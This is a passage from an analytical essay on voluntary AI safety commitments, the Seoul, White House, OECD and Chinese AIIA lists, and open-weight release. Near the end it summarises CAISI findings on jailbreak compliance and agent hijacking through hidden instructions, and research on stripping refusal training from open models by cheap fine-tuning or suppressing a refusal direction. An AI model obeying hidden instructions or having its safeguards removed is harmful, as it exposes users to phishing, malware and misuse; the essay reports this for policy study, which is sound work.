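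All twelve of METR's companies are on the Seoul list. The 2026 index covers two large non-signatories, Alibaba and DeepSeek, and neither had published a framework by June.

### Did signing make a difference?

Twelve of the twenty signatories have frameworks, and no company outside the list does. This looks like better evidence for a named list than any available for the White House commitments. The timing also supports this. A November update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) found that companies had announced more than half of the frameworks that year, as one would expect if the Paris deadline had prompted them.

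Some of the twelve frameworks would have existed anyway. Anthropic and OpenAI adopted theirs in 2023, before the Seoul signing, and the companies that signed were presumably those least opposed to writing one. The EU's code of practice and a California statute also call for similar documents, and the 2026 index links the fuller versions that five leading companies produced to approaching legal deadlines. I suspect the Seoul list brought forward several frameworks in early 2025, mostly at large companies such as Amazon and Microsoft that had the lawyers and safety staff to write them. It seems to have had little effect on companies that lacked either the staff or the inclination.

 

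### The promise to stop

The most striking promise, in paragraph IV, has fared worse than the duty to publish. The Future of Life Institute reported that by mid-2026 Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached a danger threshold. Some had made pausing depend on what their competitors did. The institute has long campaigned for strong action on AI risk, and Axios notes that several of the outside reviewers share its concerns, but the companies made these changes in published documents, so readers can check them.

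Paragraph IV makes no exception for competition. But the opening of the Seoul text allows companies' "approaches" to change, "as detailed in paragraphs I-VIII", if they publicly explain why. A company could argue that the promise to stop is one of those approaches, because it appears in paragraph IV. The opposing reading is that companies may change how they keep a promise but must still keep it. I find the second reading more natural, because a promise not to build something intolerably dangerous offers very little protection if the company can revise it once it applies. Unfortunately, the wording gives the first reading some support.

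In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each endorsed having the option to slow or pause frontier development, but only if well-resourced companies in several countries, including China, stopped at the same time on terms that others could verify. DeepSeek and Alibaba have never made the Seoul commitments, so a company considering a pause can point to them, and to any newcomer, as a reason to continue. The omissions from the list leave some developers without any obligation and also make it harder for the signatories to keep their commitments.

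### How a company joins

The UK government's official web page, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), gives no criteria for membership and no way to apply. Its history lists only the original publication and an update on 7 February 2025, with a one-line note that "additional organisations" had agreed. The page had not been updated again by June 2026, so the list had not grown for sixteen months, while new developers kept appearing.

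The four additions became known through the edited page. MLex (2025), a news service that covers regulation, noticed the change and asked the British technology ministry about it, but got no response. It is still unclear whether the ministry approached the four companies or they approached the ministry, and whether anyone invited DeepSeek or Alibaba.

No company has left the list either. The page lists Inflection and 01.AI in the same way as Anthropic, and it does not show which signatories have published a framework.

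### The OECD's open enrolment

The Seoul list grew only once, and on the same day the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, launched a scheme that works quite differently. The G7 countries had agreed on a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI in 2023, under the name of the Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP), and asked the OECD to find a way to monitor it. The OECD created a questionnaire for developers and publishes their answers in full. Bogen, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *The HAIP Reporting Framework*, count 39 questions in seven sections, on subjects such as risk assessment, security and incident management.

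Any organisation in an eligible country can submit a report at any time. It must report again every year, and the OECD can remove organisations that miss a year, give inaccurate information or act inconsistently with their reports. On paper, this addresses two weaknesses of the Seoul list, because newcomers can join without an invitation and lapsed members can be removed. However, the OECD does not check whether the substance of a report is true.

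By 19 November 2026 the OECD had published 60 reports, 25 in the first round and 35 in the second. In the second round, French organisations filed ten reports, Japanese organisations eight, American seven and Canadian four. About six in ten of the first-round organisations had reported again.

Open enrolment has attracted a mixed group, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, the Paris public transport operator RATP, and a South Korean school, Fayston Preparatory. Bogen and colleagues found that first-round reports ranged from 9 to 60 pages, and that some organisations described the whole company while others mixed in details of particular models, which makes the reports hard to compare. According to the OECD (2026), a revised version launched in May 2026 has different questions for model developers and for organisations that only use AI.

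Chinese developers, however, cannot take part in the open scheme. An organisation must be in a country that belongs to the OECD or to the Global Partnership on AI, an international forum, or that has adopted the OECD's recommendation on AI, and China meets none of these conditions. The test is wider than G7 membership, which the Future of Life Institute's index cites to explain the absence of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba, and companies from India, Israel and Romania have filed reports. Zhipu was able to join the closed list in Seoul but is excluded from the open scheme, which a new American start-up could join despite having no evident way onto the Seoul list.

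Reporting also commits a company to much less than the Seoul text does, with no thresholds and no promise to hold back a dangerous model. Even so, only six of the twenty Seoul signatories have ever filed a report: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. OECD's *The G7 Hiroshima AI Process* lists Meta and Mistral among the organisations that advised on the scheme's design. Mistral and more than fifty other organisations pledged in May 2026 to submit a report, but by 19 November neither Mistral nor Meta had one in the table.

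## Chinese developers and China's own list, 2023 to 2026

The only Chinese companies on the Seoul list are Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI. DeepSeek, Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent and Moonshot, which make many of China's best-known models, have not joined it. The White House list and the American accords of 2026 include no Chinese companies. Most of these developers have made commitments in China, though. In December 2024, seventeen Chinese firms, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent, signed commitments written by a Chinese industry alliance with the implicit backing of a government ministry.

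### Who got an invitation

The Biden administration appears never to have approached a Chinese company, but Singer (2025), in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, reports that the organisers of the Seoul list did. They contacted Chinese companies before the summit because they realised the list needed support from the world's second AI power. Singer, who co-directs the China programme at the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, doesn't name the companies or report their answers. Only Zhipu signed at the time, so the organisers probably contacted at least one other company that didn't sign. Singer warns against attributing this to a lack of interest.

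Unfamiliarity with the commitments is also a poor explanation for why the biggest firms have not signed. MLex reports that Alibaba and Tencent, two of the largest non-signatories, have both invested in MiniMax, which signed, and that Alibaba companies, Tencent and Xiaomi have all backed Zhipu, another signatory.

Politics probably played a role. Some people in the West fiercely opposed China's presence at the Bletchley summit, according to DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?*, although Chinese representatives attended that summit and the one in Seoul. The newsletter Geopolitechs, in *Notes from the Paris AI Action Summit*, reports a view among the Chinese delegation that Washington had long tried to isolate China from AI governance, partly through a network of Western safety institutes. Some Chinese experts feared that China would feel compelled to build a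 rival system.

Singer has a related explanation for the domestic list. Ideas last longer in Chinese policy if officials can trace them to Chinese roots, so China often launches its own version of an international project. For example, it announced its Global AI Governance Initiative two weeks before it signed the Bletchley declaration.

### DeepSeek's R1 and the gap with the leaders

On 20 January 2025, DeepSeek, a start-up in Hangzhou, published R1, an open-weight reasoning model that worked through problems at length before answering and competed with OpenAI's o1. Nvidia's share price plunged because DeepSeek had reportedly built the model without the most powerful chips. R1 also made it hard to maintain that a mostly Western list covered nearly all the companies at the frontier, which was still possible to believe when Zhipu signed in May 2024. Eight days after R1's release, Singer wrote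 that Chinese companies were clearly producing frontier models and hoped that more of them would sign the Seoul commitments at the Paris summit. MiniMax and 01.AI signed just before the summit, but DeepSeek did not.

The US government responded by testing DeepSeek's models. President Trump's AI Action Plan directed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST, to study Chinese frontier models and publish the results. In September 2025, CAISI found that the best American model it tested solved over 20% more software engineering and cyber tasks than DeepSeek's best, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*.

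The gap has since narrowed. China Daily reports that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* put it at less than a year in some cases. In August 2026 Zhipu launched GLM-5.3, which scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of reasoning about software vulnerabilities. Anthropic's Mythos 5 had scored 83.8% when it appeared earlier that year, according to ChinaTechNews' *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3, Edging Past Western Rivals* (2026).

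GLM-5.3 was further behind in other areas. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* compares models on Zhipu's coding benchmark, where GLM-5.3 completed 34.5% of tasks, compared with 29.5% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 39.5% for Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had released to the public in June. Zhipu was therefore at least two months behind on coding, even on its own test. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, GLM-5.3 answered 42.3% correctly, fewer than some older American models. In late 2026, the best Chinese models appear to be level with or a few months behind the best public American ones on coding and hacking, and further behind on general knowledge.

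The leading Chinese company has also changed. When the Future of Life Institute chose companies for its 2026 safety index in April, DeepSeek had no model in the top ten of the leaderboard the institute used. The institute kept DeepSeek in the index partly because of the company's sustained investment. DeepSeek released its V4 model soon afterwards. If Britain and South Korea had added DeepSeek in early 2025 and assumed that this covered the leading Chinese developers, they would have needed to look again within about a year.

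### The seventeen-company list

The Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance (AIIA), a Chinese consortium, launched its commitments on 24 December 2024. It works closely on them with the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state think tank under China's industry ministry.

The China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024) lists its signatories under their registered names. They include DeepSeek, Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and Huawei, along with all three Chinese companies now on the Seoul list. ByteDance is listed through its cloud subsidiary, Volcano Engine. Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, is not listed, and neither is StepFun, another start-up that trains large models. Moonshot is therefore on neither list, even though Singer counted its reasoning model among the rivals to o1.

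The AIIA text has six commitments, on safety teams, model testing, data security, infrastructure security, transparency and research. Singer thinks the Seoul text directly inspired it because some of the wording is identical. The two texts differ a good deal in substance, however.

| Subject | Seoul, May 2024 | AIIA, December 2024 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Models covered | Mainly frontier models | AI models in general, with extra attention to large ones |
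| Red-teaming | By company staff and outsiders, for severe threats | By dedicated experts, before each release or update |
| Model weights | Protect unreleased weights from theft | No mention; covers data, software and hardware |
| Open-source releases | No specific duty | "Appropriate safety measures" |
| Thresholds | Set levels at which a risk becomes intolerable | Define "realistic safety risk baselines" |
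| Stopping | No development or release if safeguards can't keep risk below the threshold | No equivalent |
| Disclosure | Publish a safety framework by the Paris summit | Disclose safety measures, capabilities, limitations and risks, with no deadline |

The AIIA list has better coverage. Its scope doesn't depend on how a model compares with the best in the world, so a company that always trails the leaders still has to test everything it releases. The list also mentions open-source releases, which matters because Chinese companies release many of their models openly.

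The AIIA commitments are much weaker than the Seoul ones on severe risks. If tests showed that a new model could guide an amateur through making a pathogen, a Seoul signatory would have to hold it back until safeguards reduced the risk enough. An AIIA signatory must have a process for reducing risks and tell the public about potential ones, perhaps in the service agreement, but none of its six commitments would stop it from releasing the model. The AIIA's testing commitment focuses on how reliably models perform in fields such as education, healthcare, finance and law, and doesn't mention weapons.

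Singer suggests that Beijing may have seen red lines as too restrictive at a time when it wanted AI to boost the economy and worried about the lasting effects of its earlier crackdown on technology companies. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) likewise judged that Chinese leaders' immediate priority was innovation and growth, although they had signalled some concern about safety.

### What happened after the signing

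CAICT soon asked signatories to describe their safety teams and testing data by 15 March 2025, and pointed them to OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety frameworks as references, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025). The Seoul list has no ministry-backed body that asks companies what they have done. The alliance also has some history of anticipating law. Singer traces China's rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes to recommendations that AIIA working groups made in 2019 and 2020.

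The results so far are limited. In July 2025, CAICT published brief summaries of 43 common practices. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) found them too generic to reveal much about any one company. The alliance revised the commitments at the same time. The sixth now includes assessing the abuse of AI in high-risk scenarios, and a new seventh commits companies to take part in international discussions of AI safety, but neither change introduced a threshold.

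By then, the phone makers Honor and Vivo, the telecoms equipment maker ZTE, and the security firms Sangfor and Qi An Xin had also joined. None is a leading developer of large models, so their joining did little to extend coverage of frontier developers.

It is less clear whether DeepSeek is still fully involved. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* (2025) describes it as conspicuously absent from the second round of commitments. But Concordia AI reports that the five newcomers joined the original seventeen, including DeepSeek, so its absence from the July round was probably not a withdrawal.

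More lists have followed for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on a user's behalf. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* reports that thirteen Chinese companies signed agent safety commitments led by the AIIA. In November 2026 CAICT and nineteen other organisations, including Huawei, Alibaba, Tencent and Xiaomi, launched a self-discipline convention on agents. ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Tech Giants and State Academy Issue National Self-Discipline Pact* (2026) lists its eight measures. Four cover trust, security, governance and user protection. The other four cover shared infrastructure, compatibility between systems, wider use in industry and wider access, which are closer to industrial policy than to safety.

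In July 2025 the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory, which is on neither list, published the Chinese document that most resembles a Seoul safety framework. This risk management framework sets red lines and early warning signs for dangers such as cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and AI systems that copy themselves. The laboratory also tested 18 leading models, from China and elsewhere, against them. Concordia AI, which co-wrote the framework, calls it China's first comprehensive framework for severe risks. The laboratory is a research institute and cannot bind Zhipu or DeepSeek, but its framework shows that Chinese researchers could write such a document. That makes it harder to excuse the three Chinese Seoul signatories for not producing one.

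### Binding rules at home

A company outside the Western lists may still face legal duties in China. In *AI Policy in China*, Ng, of Concordia AI, describes Chinese policy as layers running from binding regulation to voluntary standards. The main binding rules for chatbots are the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, in force since 15 August 2023. Anyone who offers the public in mainland China a generative AI service that could shape public opinion must complete a security assessment and register with the government. By the end of 2024, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, had registered about 300 services.

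These measures regulate activities, so they apply to a new company as soon as it opens its service to the public. Moonshot has signed neither list but cannot legally offer Kimi to the Chinese public without following the measures. A more recent, narrower regulation prohibits services that offer minors a virtual partner or family member, as Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* explains.

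The registration rules mostly address a different danger from the one the Seoul list was meant for. The technical standard that accompanies them requires a company to put at least 1,000 test questions to its model and get acceptable answers to at least 90% of them. The 31 risks it lists start with content that violates "core socialist values" and include discrimination, breaches of commercial rules and infringements of people's rights. Hacking and biological weapons are not specifically among them, so a model could pass easily and still be very good at finding ways into computer systems.

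The measures also exempt developers that do not serve the public in mainland China. If a company publishes a model's weights and someone in Brazil downloads them, Chinese registration does not protect the people that user might harm. The revision of China's Cybersecurity Law added a clause on AI but no new legal requirements, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23*.

This may be changing. *China's AI rise is powered by open-weight models* (Shen, July 2026) reported that policy analysts expected China's approach to open weights to shift as Zhipu's models caught up with the frontier. In October, two ministries proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including limits on tools that write malicious code or find vulnerabilities (EconoTimes, *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public*, 2026). Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* newsletter interpreted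 the proposal as "not the end of open weight". CAICT has also invited companies to register for a first batch of safety evaluations in 2026 (ChinAI, *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*).

### Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI as signatories

In January 2025, eight months after Zhipu signed in Seoul, the US Commerce Department put it on the Entity List, alleging that its research helped modernise China's military. Zhipu denies having military ties. Exporting American technology to a listed company requires a licence, which the government usually refuses.

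The listing had nothing to do with the Seoul commitments, and Zhipu remained a signatory. But it makes some of the commitments harder to carry out, because most of Zhipu's fellow signatories are American. AI Frontiers discusses the similar case of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, which the United States listed in March 2025. The Entity List does not forbid non-commercial contact, but the boundaries are unclear for a technical subject like AI, and organisations tend to avoid such contact. An American laboratory that found a flaw in Zhipu's safeguards might well ask its lawyers before sending the details. The listing restricts what Americans can send to Zhipu but does not stop them from downloading its models.

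Zhipu has still not published a safety framework, but its chief executive, Zhang Peng, signed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is scientific consensus that it is safe. Zhang was the only leader to have signed among the eight companies compared in Future of Life Institute's *Endorsement of the Oct 2025 Superintelligence Statement* (2025). Nobody from DeepSeek or Alibaba had signed.

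Zhipu's handling of GLM-5.3 in August 2026 came closer to what the Seoul text asks for. The company let security firms and university researchers attack the model, trained it to refuse malicious tasks, and added systems to screen risky requests and monitor its work. It also delayed releasing the model's weights because of the cyber risk. ChinaTechNews' *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) quotes a Concordia AI researcher who believed that no Chinese laboratory had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds before.

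The weights were public by 22 October. The screening and monitoring run on Zhipu's computers, so people who download the model get only its trained refusals, which they can remove. Zhipu may have had good reasons to think the risk had fallen by then, but it has published no thresholds, so outsiders can't check whether the release was consistent with its Seoul promise.

Of the other two, MiniMax still trains its own models but had not published a framework at METR's last count. 01.AI largely stopped training large models in early 2025, around the time it signed the Seoul commitments. It turned to building business products, many of them on models from DeepSeek, which has not signed.

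### Do signatories behave better?

The best available comparison is the Future of Life Institute's index of July 2026. The institute collected evidence on nine companies, organised it under 37 indicators in six areas, and sent it to seven outside experts, including Stuart Russell of Berkeley and Yi Zeng of Renmin University in Beijing. Each expert gave letter grades in the areas they knew, without fixed weights for the indicators. The institute then averaged the grades on the US grade-point scale, where an A is 4.0 and an F is 0.

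| Company | On the Seoul list | Grade | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | yes | C+ | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | yes | C | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | yes | C | 2.01 |
| Meta | yes | D+ | 1.32 |
| Zhipu | yes | D- | 0.88 |
| Alibaba | no | D- | 0.87 |
| xAI | yes | F | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | no | F | 0.47 |
| Mistral | yes | F | 0.33 |

The seven Seoul signatories average 1.45 and the two non-signatories 0.67, but the difference comes entirely from the four large American developers at the top. The other three signatories, Zhipu, xAI and Mistral, average 0.62, slightly below the non-signatories.

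The comparison between Zhipu and Alibaba is more informative, because both work under the same laws and signed the Chinese commitments. Only Zhipu signed in Seoul, and their scores differ by 0.01. One of the 37 indicators is about the Seoul commitments, which gave Zhipu a small built-in advantage, yet both companies got a D in the area that includes it. Zhipu did better than Alibaba in one respect, because it answered the institute's survey, while Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not.

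The index has a Western slant. It relies on public documents, which Chinese companies publish less often, and one indicator covers the G7 reporting scheme, which Chinese companies cannot join. To try to correct this, the Future of Life Institute gave the experts a summary of Chinese regulation for each area. It concluded that the ratings of Zhipu, Alibaba and DeepSeek largely reflected those regulations, not leadership by the companies, and quoted a description of deferring entirely to government guidance as "complete passivity". On chatbot content, a Chinese company could reasonably reply that governments should want companies to follow the law, and that American companies write their own policies partly because they have had so little law to follow. That defence is weaker for weapons and hacking, where the Chinese rules are thin.

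Chinese developers rarely publish safety test results. The research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine Chinese developers released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. It could match published safety results to only 31 of them (3.6%), and only nine models had results by launch day, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). Seven of the nine developers had signed the AIIA's transparency commitment, either directly or through a subsidiary, and two of those seven, Zhipu and MiniMax, are also on the Seoul list. The 3.6% figure is a somewhat unfair measure of the commitments, since it includes several years before anyone had made them, and the companies may have run tests privately. Even so, it is hard to believe that the commitments made disclosure normal.

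CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek, by contrast, tested the models directly. It compared three DeepSeek models (R1, an updated R1 from May 2025 and V3.1) with four American ones (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4) on 19 benchmarks, some public and some that CAISI had built privately. When overtly malicious requests were worded with a common jailbreaking technique to get around refusals, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of them, compared with 8% for the American models.

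CAISI also tested agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads while working for a user. Agents based on the same DeepSeek model were 12 times as likely as the American ones to follow the hidden instructions. In the simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole passwords.

The evaluation's political framing calls for some caution. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented it as a comparison of "American vs. adversary AI", and some of its other measures, such as how often models repeat Chinese Communist Party narratives, have little to do with severe risk. But the jailbreak gap is too large to be an effect of presentation, and it cannot be simply a difference between closed and open models, because gpt-oss is open-weight.

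The evaluation is weak evidence about the Seoul commitments, since DeepSeek differs from OpenAI and Anthropic in many ways besides not having signed them. It is stronger evidence about the AIIA list. In December 2024 DeepSeek promised to have experts test its models rigorously before each release or update, and five months later it released the model that complied with 94% of the requests. DeepSeek may still have met the literal terms of its promise, because the commitment requires tests but sets no standard that a model has to pass.

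Some companies that never joined the Seoul list have also taken precautions. Concordia AI's newsletter reported in October 2026 that Moonshot was curbing Kimi's use for cyber offence and that ByteDance had a new safety department. Moonshot had made neither the Seoul nor the AIIA commitments, so it must have had another reason to act, perhaps commercial caution or pressure from regulators.

Chinese developers respond to worries about open weights mainly by arguing that the models help defenders. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports their argument that security teams can inspect, modify and deploy such models themselves. Zhipu and its partners provide some evidence for this, having used GLM models to find more than 2,400 flaws in widely used software, including the Linux kernel. But attackers can download the same models. Axios'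 *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) describes research by the security company Dream, which found that someone had used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government.

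## New companies and open-weight developers, 2023 to 2026

A list of named companies also goes out of date in the countries that wrote it. Since the White House announced its first seven signatories in July 2023, new American and European companies have trained notable models, and one of the seven has stopped competing. The table gives the dates for seven developers. It includes Anthropic and Inflection, the two youngest of the original signatories, for comparison.

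| Developer | Founded | First notable model | White House list | Seoul list |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | 2021 | Claude, March 2023 | July 2023 | May 2024 |
| Inflection | 2022 | Inflection-1, June 2023 | July 2023 | May 2024 |
| xAI (now SpaceXAI) | March 2023 | Grok, November 2023 | no | May 2024 |
| Mistral | April 2023 | Mistral 7B, September 2023 | no | May 2024 |
| Reflection | March 2024 | Beam, October 2026 | no | no |
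| Safe Superintelligence | June 2024 | none by 26 August 2026 | no | no |
| Thinking Machines | February 2025 | Inkling, July 2026 | no | no |

The date for Thinking Machines is its public launch by Mira Murati, formerly OpenAI's chief technology officer.

### xAI and Inflection

Elon Musk founded xAI in Nevada in March 2023, according to *Timeline of xAI*, and announced it on 12 July (Metz and McBride, 2023, *Elon Musk unveils A.I. startup with execs from DeepMind and Microsoft*). Nine days later, the first seven companies made their safety commitments at the White House. xAI had no product at the time, and officials looking for companies that were training large AI systems had little reason to consider it.

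That explains xAI's absence from the White House list in July 2023, but not over the following year. In November 2023 xAI released its first model to a "select group", and Musk called it the best in existence in some important respects, according to Fortune (2023). The company signed the Seoul commitments in May 2024. Apple joined the White House list two months later, but xAI did not. Musk was on poor terms with the Biden administration, which may have made either side reluctant. The omission mattered less after Seoul, because the Seoul text repeats most of the White House promises.

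xAI has since become part of SpaceX, Musk's rocket company. It took the name SpaceXAI in July 2026, five months after the merger, according to Moon (2026), in *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI*. The next month it released a new flagship, Grok 4.6 (SiliconANGLE's *SpaceXAI releases flagship Grok 4.6 model with advanced reasoning capabilities* (2026)). The Seoul text names xAI and has no provision for mergers or changes of name. The promise presumably follows the business, but nobody has the job of confirming that.

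After the merger, a signatory's parent company also agreed to supply a non-signatory. In June 2026 Reflection, an American start-up on neither list, signed a $6.3 billion deal with SpaceX for access to Nvidia chips at SpaceX's Colossus 2 data centre, according to Forlini's *Reflection AI unveils its first open model, Beam* (2026). The Seoul commitments allow this because they cover a signatory's own models, not the computing power it sells to others.

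In early March 2024, Inflection released a model that it described as approaching GPT-4. Later that month, Microsoft hired two of Inflection's three founders, Mustafa Suleyman and Karén Simonyan, and most of its staff of about 70. Microsoft reportedly paid Inflection about $650 million, mostly for a licence to its models. The remaining company turned to selling AI services to businesses.

Two months after losing staff to Microsoft, Inflection signed the Seoul commitments, as did Microsoft. AGORA's copy of the text lists Inflection among the signatories. Inflection promised to hold back a dangerous frontier model, but by then it had little prospect of building one.

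Most of the new companies were founded by people who left signatories. Former Google DeepMind researchers founded Reflection, Murati and Safe Superintelligence's Ilya Sutskever came from OpenAI, and Mistral's three founders came from Google DeepMind and Meta. Researchers bring their skills to a new company, but their former employer's commitments don't apply there.

### How fast a fixed list ages

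None of the five companies founded since the start of 2023 joined the White House list, and only the two oldest, xAI and Mistral, joined the Seoul one. Both existed before the White House list did, but neither had released a model by 12 September 2023, when the second group signed. Mistral released its first about two weeks later. This fits the pattern of Apple, which signed after a product launch.

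Mistral launched its first model five months after its founding, and xAI did so after eight months. Thinking Machines took 17 months and Reflection took 31. A government that reviewed its list once a year would therefore have reached Thinking Machines and Reflection before their first launches, but it could have missed the launch of either Mistral's or xAI's first model.

Omissions from the lists took different amounts of time to matter. The first models from Mistral and xAI were well behind GPT-4, but in July 2025 xAI's Grok 4 ranked first on a widely used index of model ability from the testing company Artificial Analysis. The White House list, then about two years old, therefore lacked the developer of arguably the strongest public model. The Seoul list became outdated sooner, because DeepSeek, which was not on it, released R1 only eight months after the summit.

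The American newcomers outside the Seoul list have not yet come that close. Reflection told Forlini that Beam's scores were similar to those of GLM-5.2, a model that Zhipu had already replaced by August. Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling* (2026) states that the Inkling model is not the strongest available, open or closed. On one leaderboard that ranks models by blind human comparisons of the web applications they build, Inkling tied with Claude Opus 4.6, an older Anthropic model, and trailed the leader by 76 points.

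Safe Superintelligence is harder to judge. According to the Chinese news report *Ilya新模型要来了？* (凤凰网, 2026), the company published no research in its first two years, and its website long had little more than a short mission statement and a recruitment page. Investors nonetheless valued it at $32 billion in 2025. It had raised $7 billion by August 2026, when rumours of a first model were circulating, according to Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026).

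A list that officials build from well-known products is likely to miss a company like Safe Superintelligence. Parts of the White House text would also have required little of the company, because they call for red-teaming and public reports only for significant public releases. The Seoul text suits it better, because some of its promises apply before release. The company's omission from the Seoul list therefore matters more than its omission from the White House list.

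None of these companies was hard to find. By May 2026 Reflection had agreed to supply models to the US Department of Energy and the Department of War, five months before it unveiled a model. Its SpaceX deal was public four months before Beam. A spending threshold, like Ball and Ramakrishnan's $1 billion test, would have had a good chance of covering Reflection that summer. A government that buys a company's models could also write safety terms into the contract, whether or not the company is on a list.

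The table makes lists look worse than they are, because it includes only new companies that became important. Most AI start-ups from these years never trained a notable model, so a government that had invited them all would have had a long list of mostly irrelevant companies.

### Open-weight developers on and off the lists

Several companies that publish model weights signed the commitments. Meta and IBM signed both the White House and Seoul commitments, Stability AI signed the White House commitments, and Mistral and the Technology Innovation Institute signed the Seoul ones. Some of the leading American open models of 2026 also come from signatories. According to Forlini, the highest-ranked American model in October on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models, was Nvidia's Nemotron, in sixth place. The next was OpenAI's gpt-oss, in nineteenth. Chinese companies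 made most of the open models ranked above them.

Reflection and Thinking Machines are the main American open-weight companies on neither list. In October 2026, Reflection published Beam's weights and its recipes for post-training, the later stage in which developers shape a model's behaviour (Deutscher (2026), in *Reflection AI open-sources Beam’s weights, post-training recipes*).

Two non-profits are also missing. The Allen Institute for AI in Seattle publishes the training data and code for its OLMo models as well as the weights. EleutherAI, which began in 2020 as a volunteer collective, released some of the largest open language models of their time. In July 2023 it joined Hugging Face, GitHub and others in asking European legislators for requirements that open-source developers could realistically meet. Both organisations' models were well behind the industry leaders by 2023, so the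 White House's July clause would have exempted them from most of the commitments even if they had signed.

### The commitments once weights are public

The White House text never mentions open release, so its eight commitments have to be applied to it one at a time.

1. **Red-teaming.** A developer can test a model before publishing it, but the model it tests may not be the one people end up using. The test is informative only if the testers also try retraining the model to misbehave.
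2. **Information sharing.** The text mentions sharing attempts to get round safeguards. A company that runs its own model sees those attempts in its records, while an open-weight developer sees only what happens on its own servers.
3. **Weight security.** This covers "proprietary and unreleased" weights, so it lapses on publication. Until then it still has value, because it leaves the decision to publish with the developer and not with a thief.
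4. **Rewards for finding flaws.** These may work better for open models, because outsiders can examine the model itself. But a repair reaches only the users who install it.
5. **Marking audio and images.** A user who runs the software can switch the marking off. In the published code for Stable Diffusion, Stability AI's image generator, the watermark was a separate step that users could delete.
6. **Public reporting.** A developer can do this in full, though its report describes only the version it published. It can list inappropriate uses but can't prevent them.
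7. **Research on risks to society.** Publication does not interfere with this, and it lets researchers elsewhere do the same work.
8. **Help with society's greatest challenges.** This is also unaffected. Laboratories that can't send patients' data to an outside company may even prefer a model they can run themselves.

Publishing a model's weights ends one commitment, weakens three or four, and leaves the rest roughly as they were. It most damages the commitments that depend on the developer still controlling the model.

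The Seoul promises are stricter for open models than they look. Suppose a company sets its limit for intolerable risk at 50, and its new model scores 80 without safeguards. Filters and monitoring on the company's own computers bring the score down to 20, so the company can offer the model online. If it publishes the weights, anyone can run the model without the filters, and the score is close to 80. AGORA's text supports this reading, since under it companies should consider how effective their safeguards are against "foreseeable use and misuse", and the removal of safeguards is easy to foresee. An open-weight signatory should therefore hold back some models that a closed one could sell.

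It also has to get the decision right first time, because it can't withdraw the weights later.

### How easily safeguards come off

Developers' standard safeguard inside a model is to train it to refuse harmful requests. In *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B* (2023), Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish retrained Meta's largest open chat model of the time on a single graphics processor for less than $200. The retrained model refused about 1% of harmful requests on two tests and largely kept its general abilities. A year later, in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi and colleagues found that in each of 13 open chat models, refusal depended on one identifiable pattern of internal activity, which a user could suppress.

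How much an attacker gains from this depends on the model's capabilities. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025, its researchers trained a copy to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and hacking. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace and colleagues reported that the copy still did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below its "High" danger threshold. They judged that gpt-oss might slightly raise what open models could do in biology.

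A possible remedy is to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model from the start. Researchers at EleutherAI and Britain's AI Security Institute tried this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) by removing texts about biological threats from the training data. The resulting models withstood 10,000 steps of retraining on 300 million tokens (word fragments) of such text, far more than earlier defences had. But they could still use dangerous information that a user put into the request, and they were small, with about 7 billion parameters compared with Inkling's 975 billion. Thinking Machines Lab's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) describes removing specialised dangerous knowledge as an active research question, not an established solution.

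Most people who alter published models have not signed the commitments. The White House text has a line about companies' different roles that could describe someone who adapts another company's model, but the text binds only those who sign. Altering a model also takes less skill than it used to. When Thinking Machines released Inkling, it asked the model to retrain itself never to use the letter "e". Inkling wrote the training data and the code, ran the job and checked the result. The demonstration was harmless and ran on Thinking Machines' own retraining service, where the company could refuse a dangerous job, but the company has no such control over downloaded copies.

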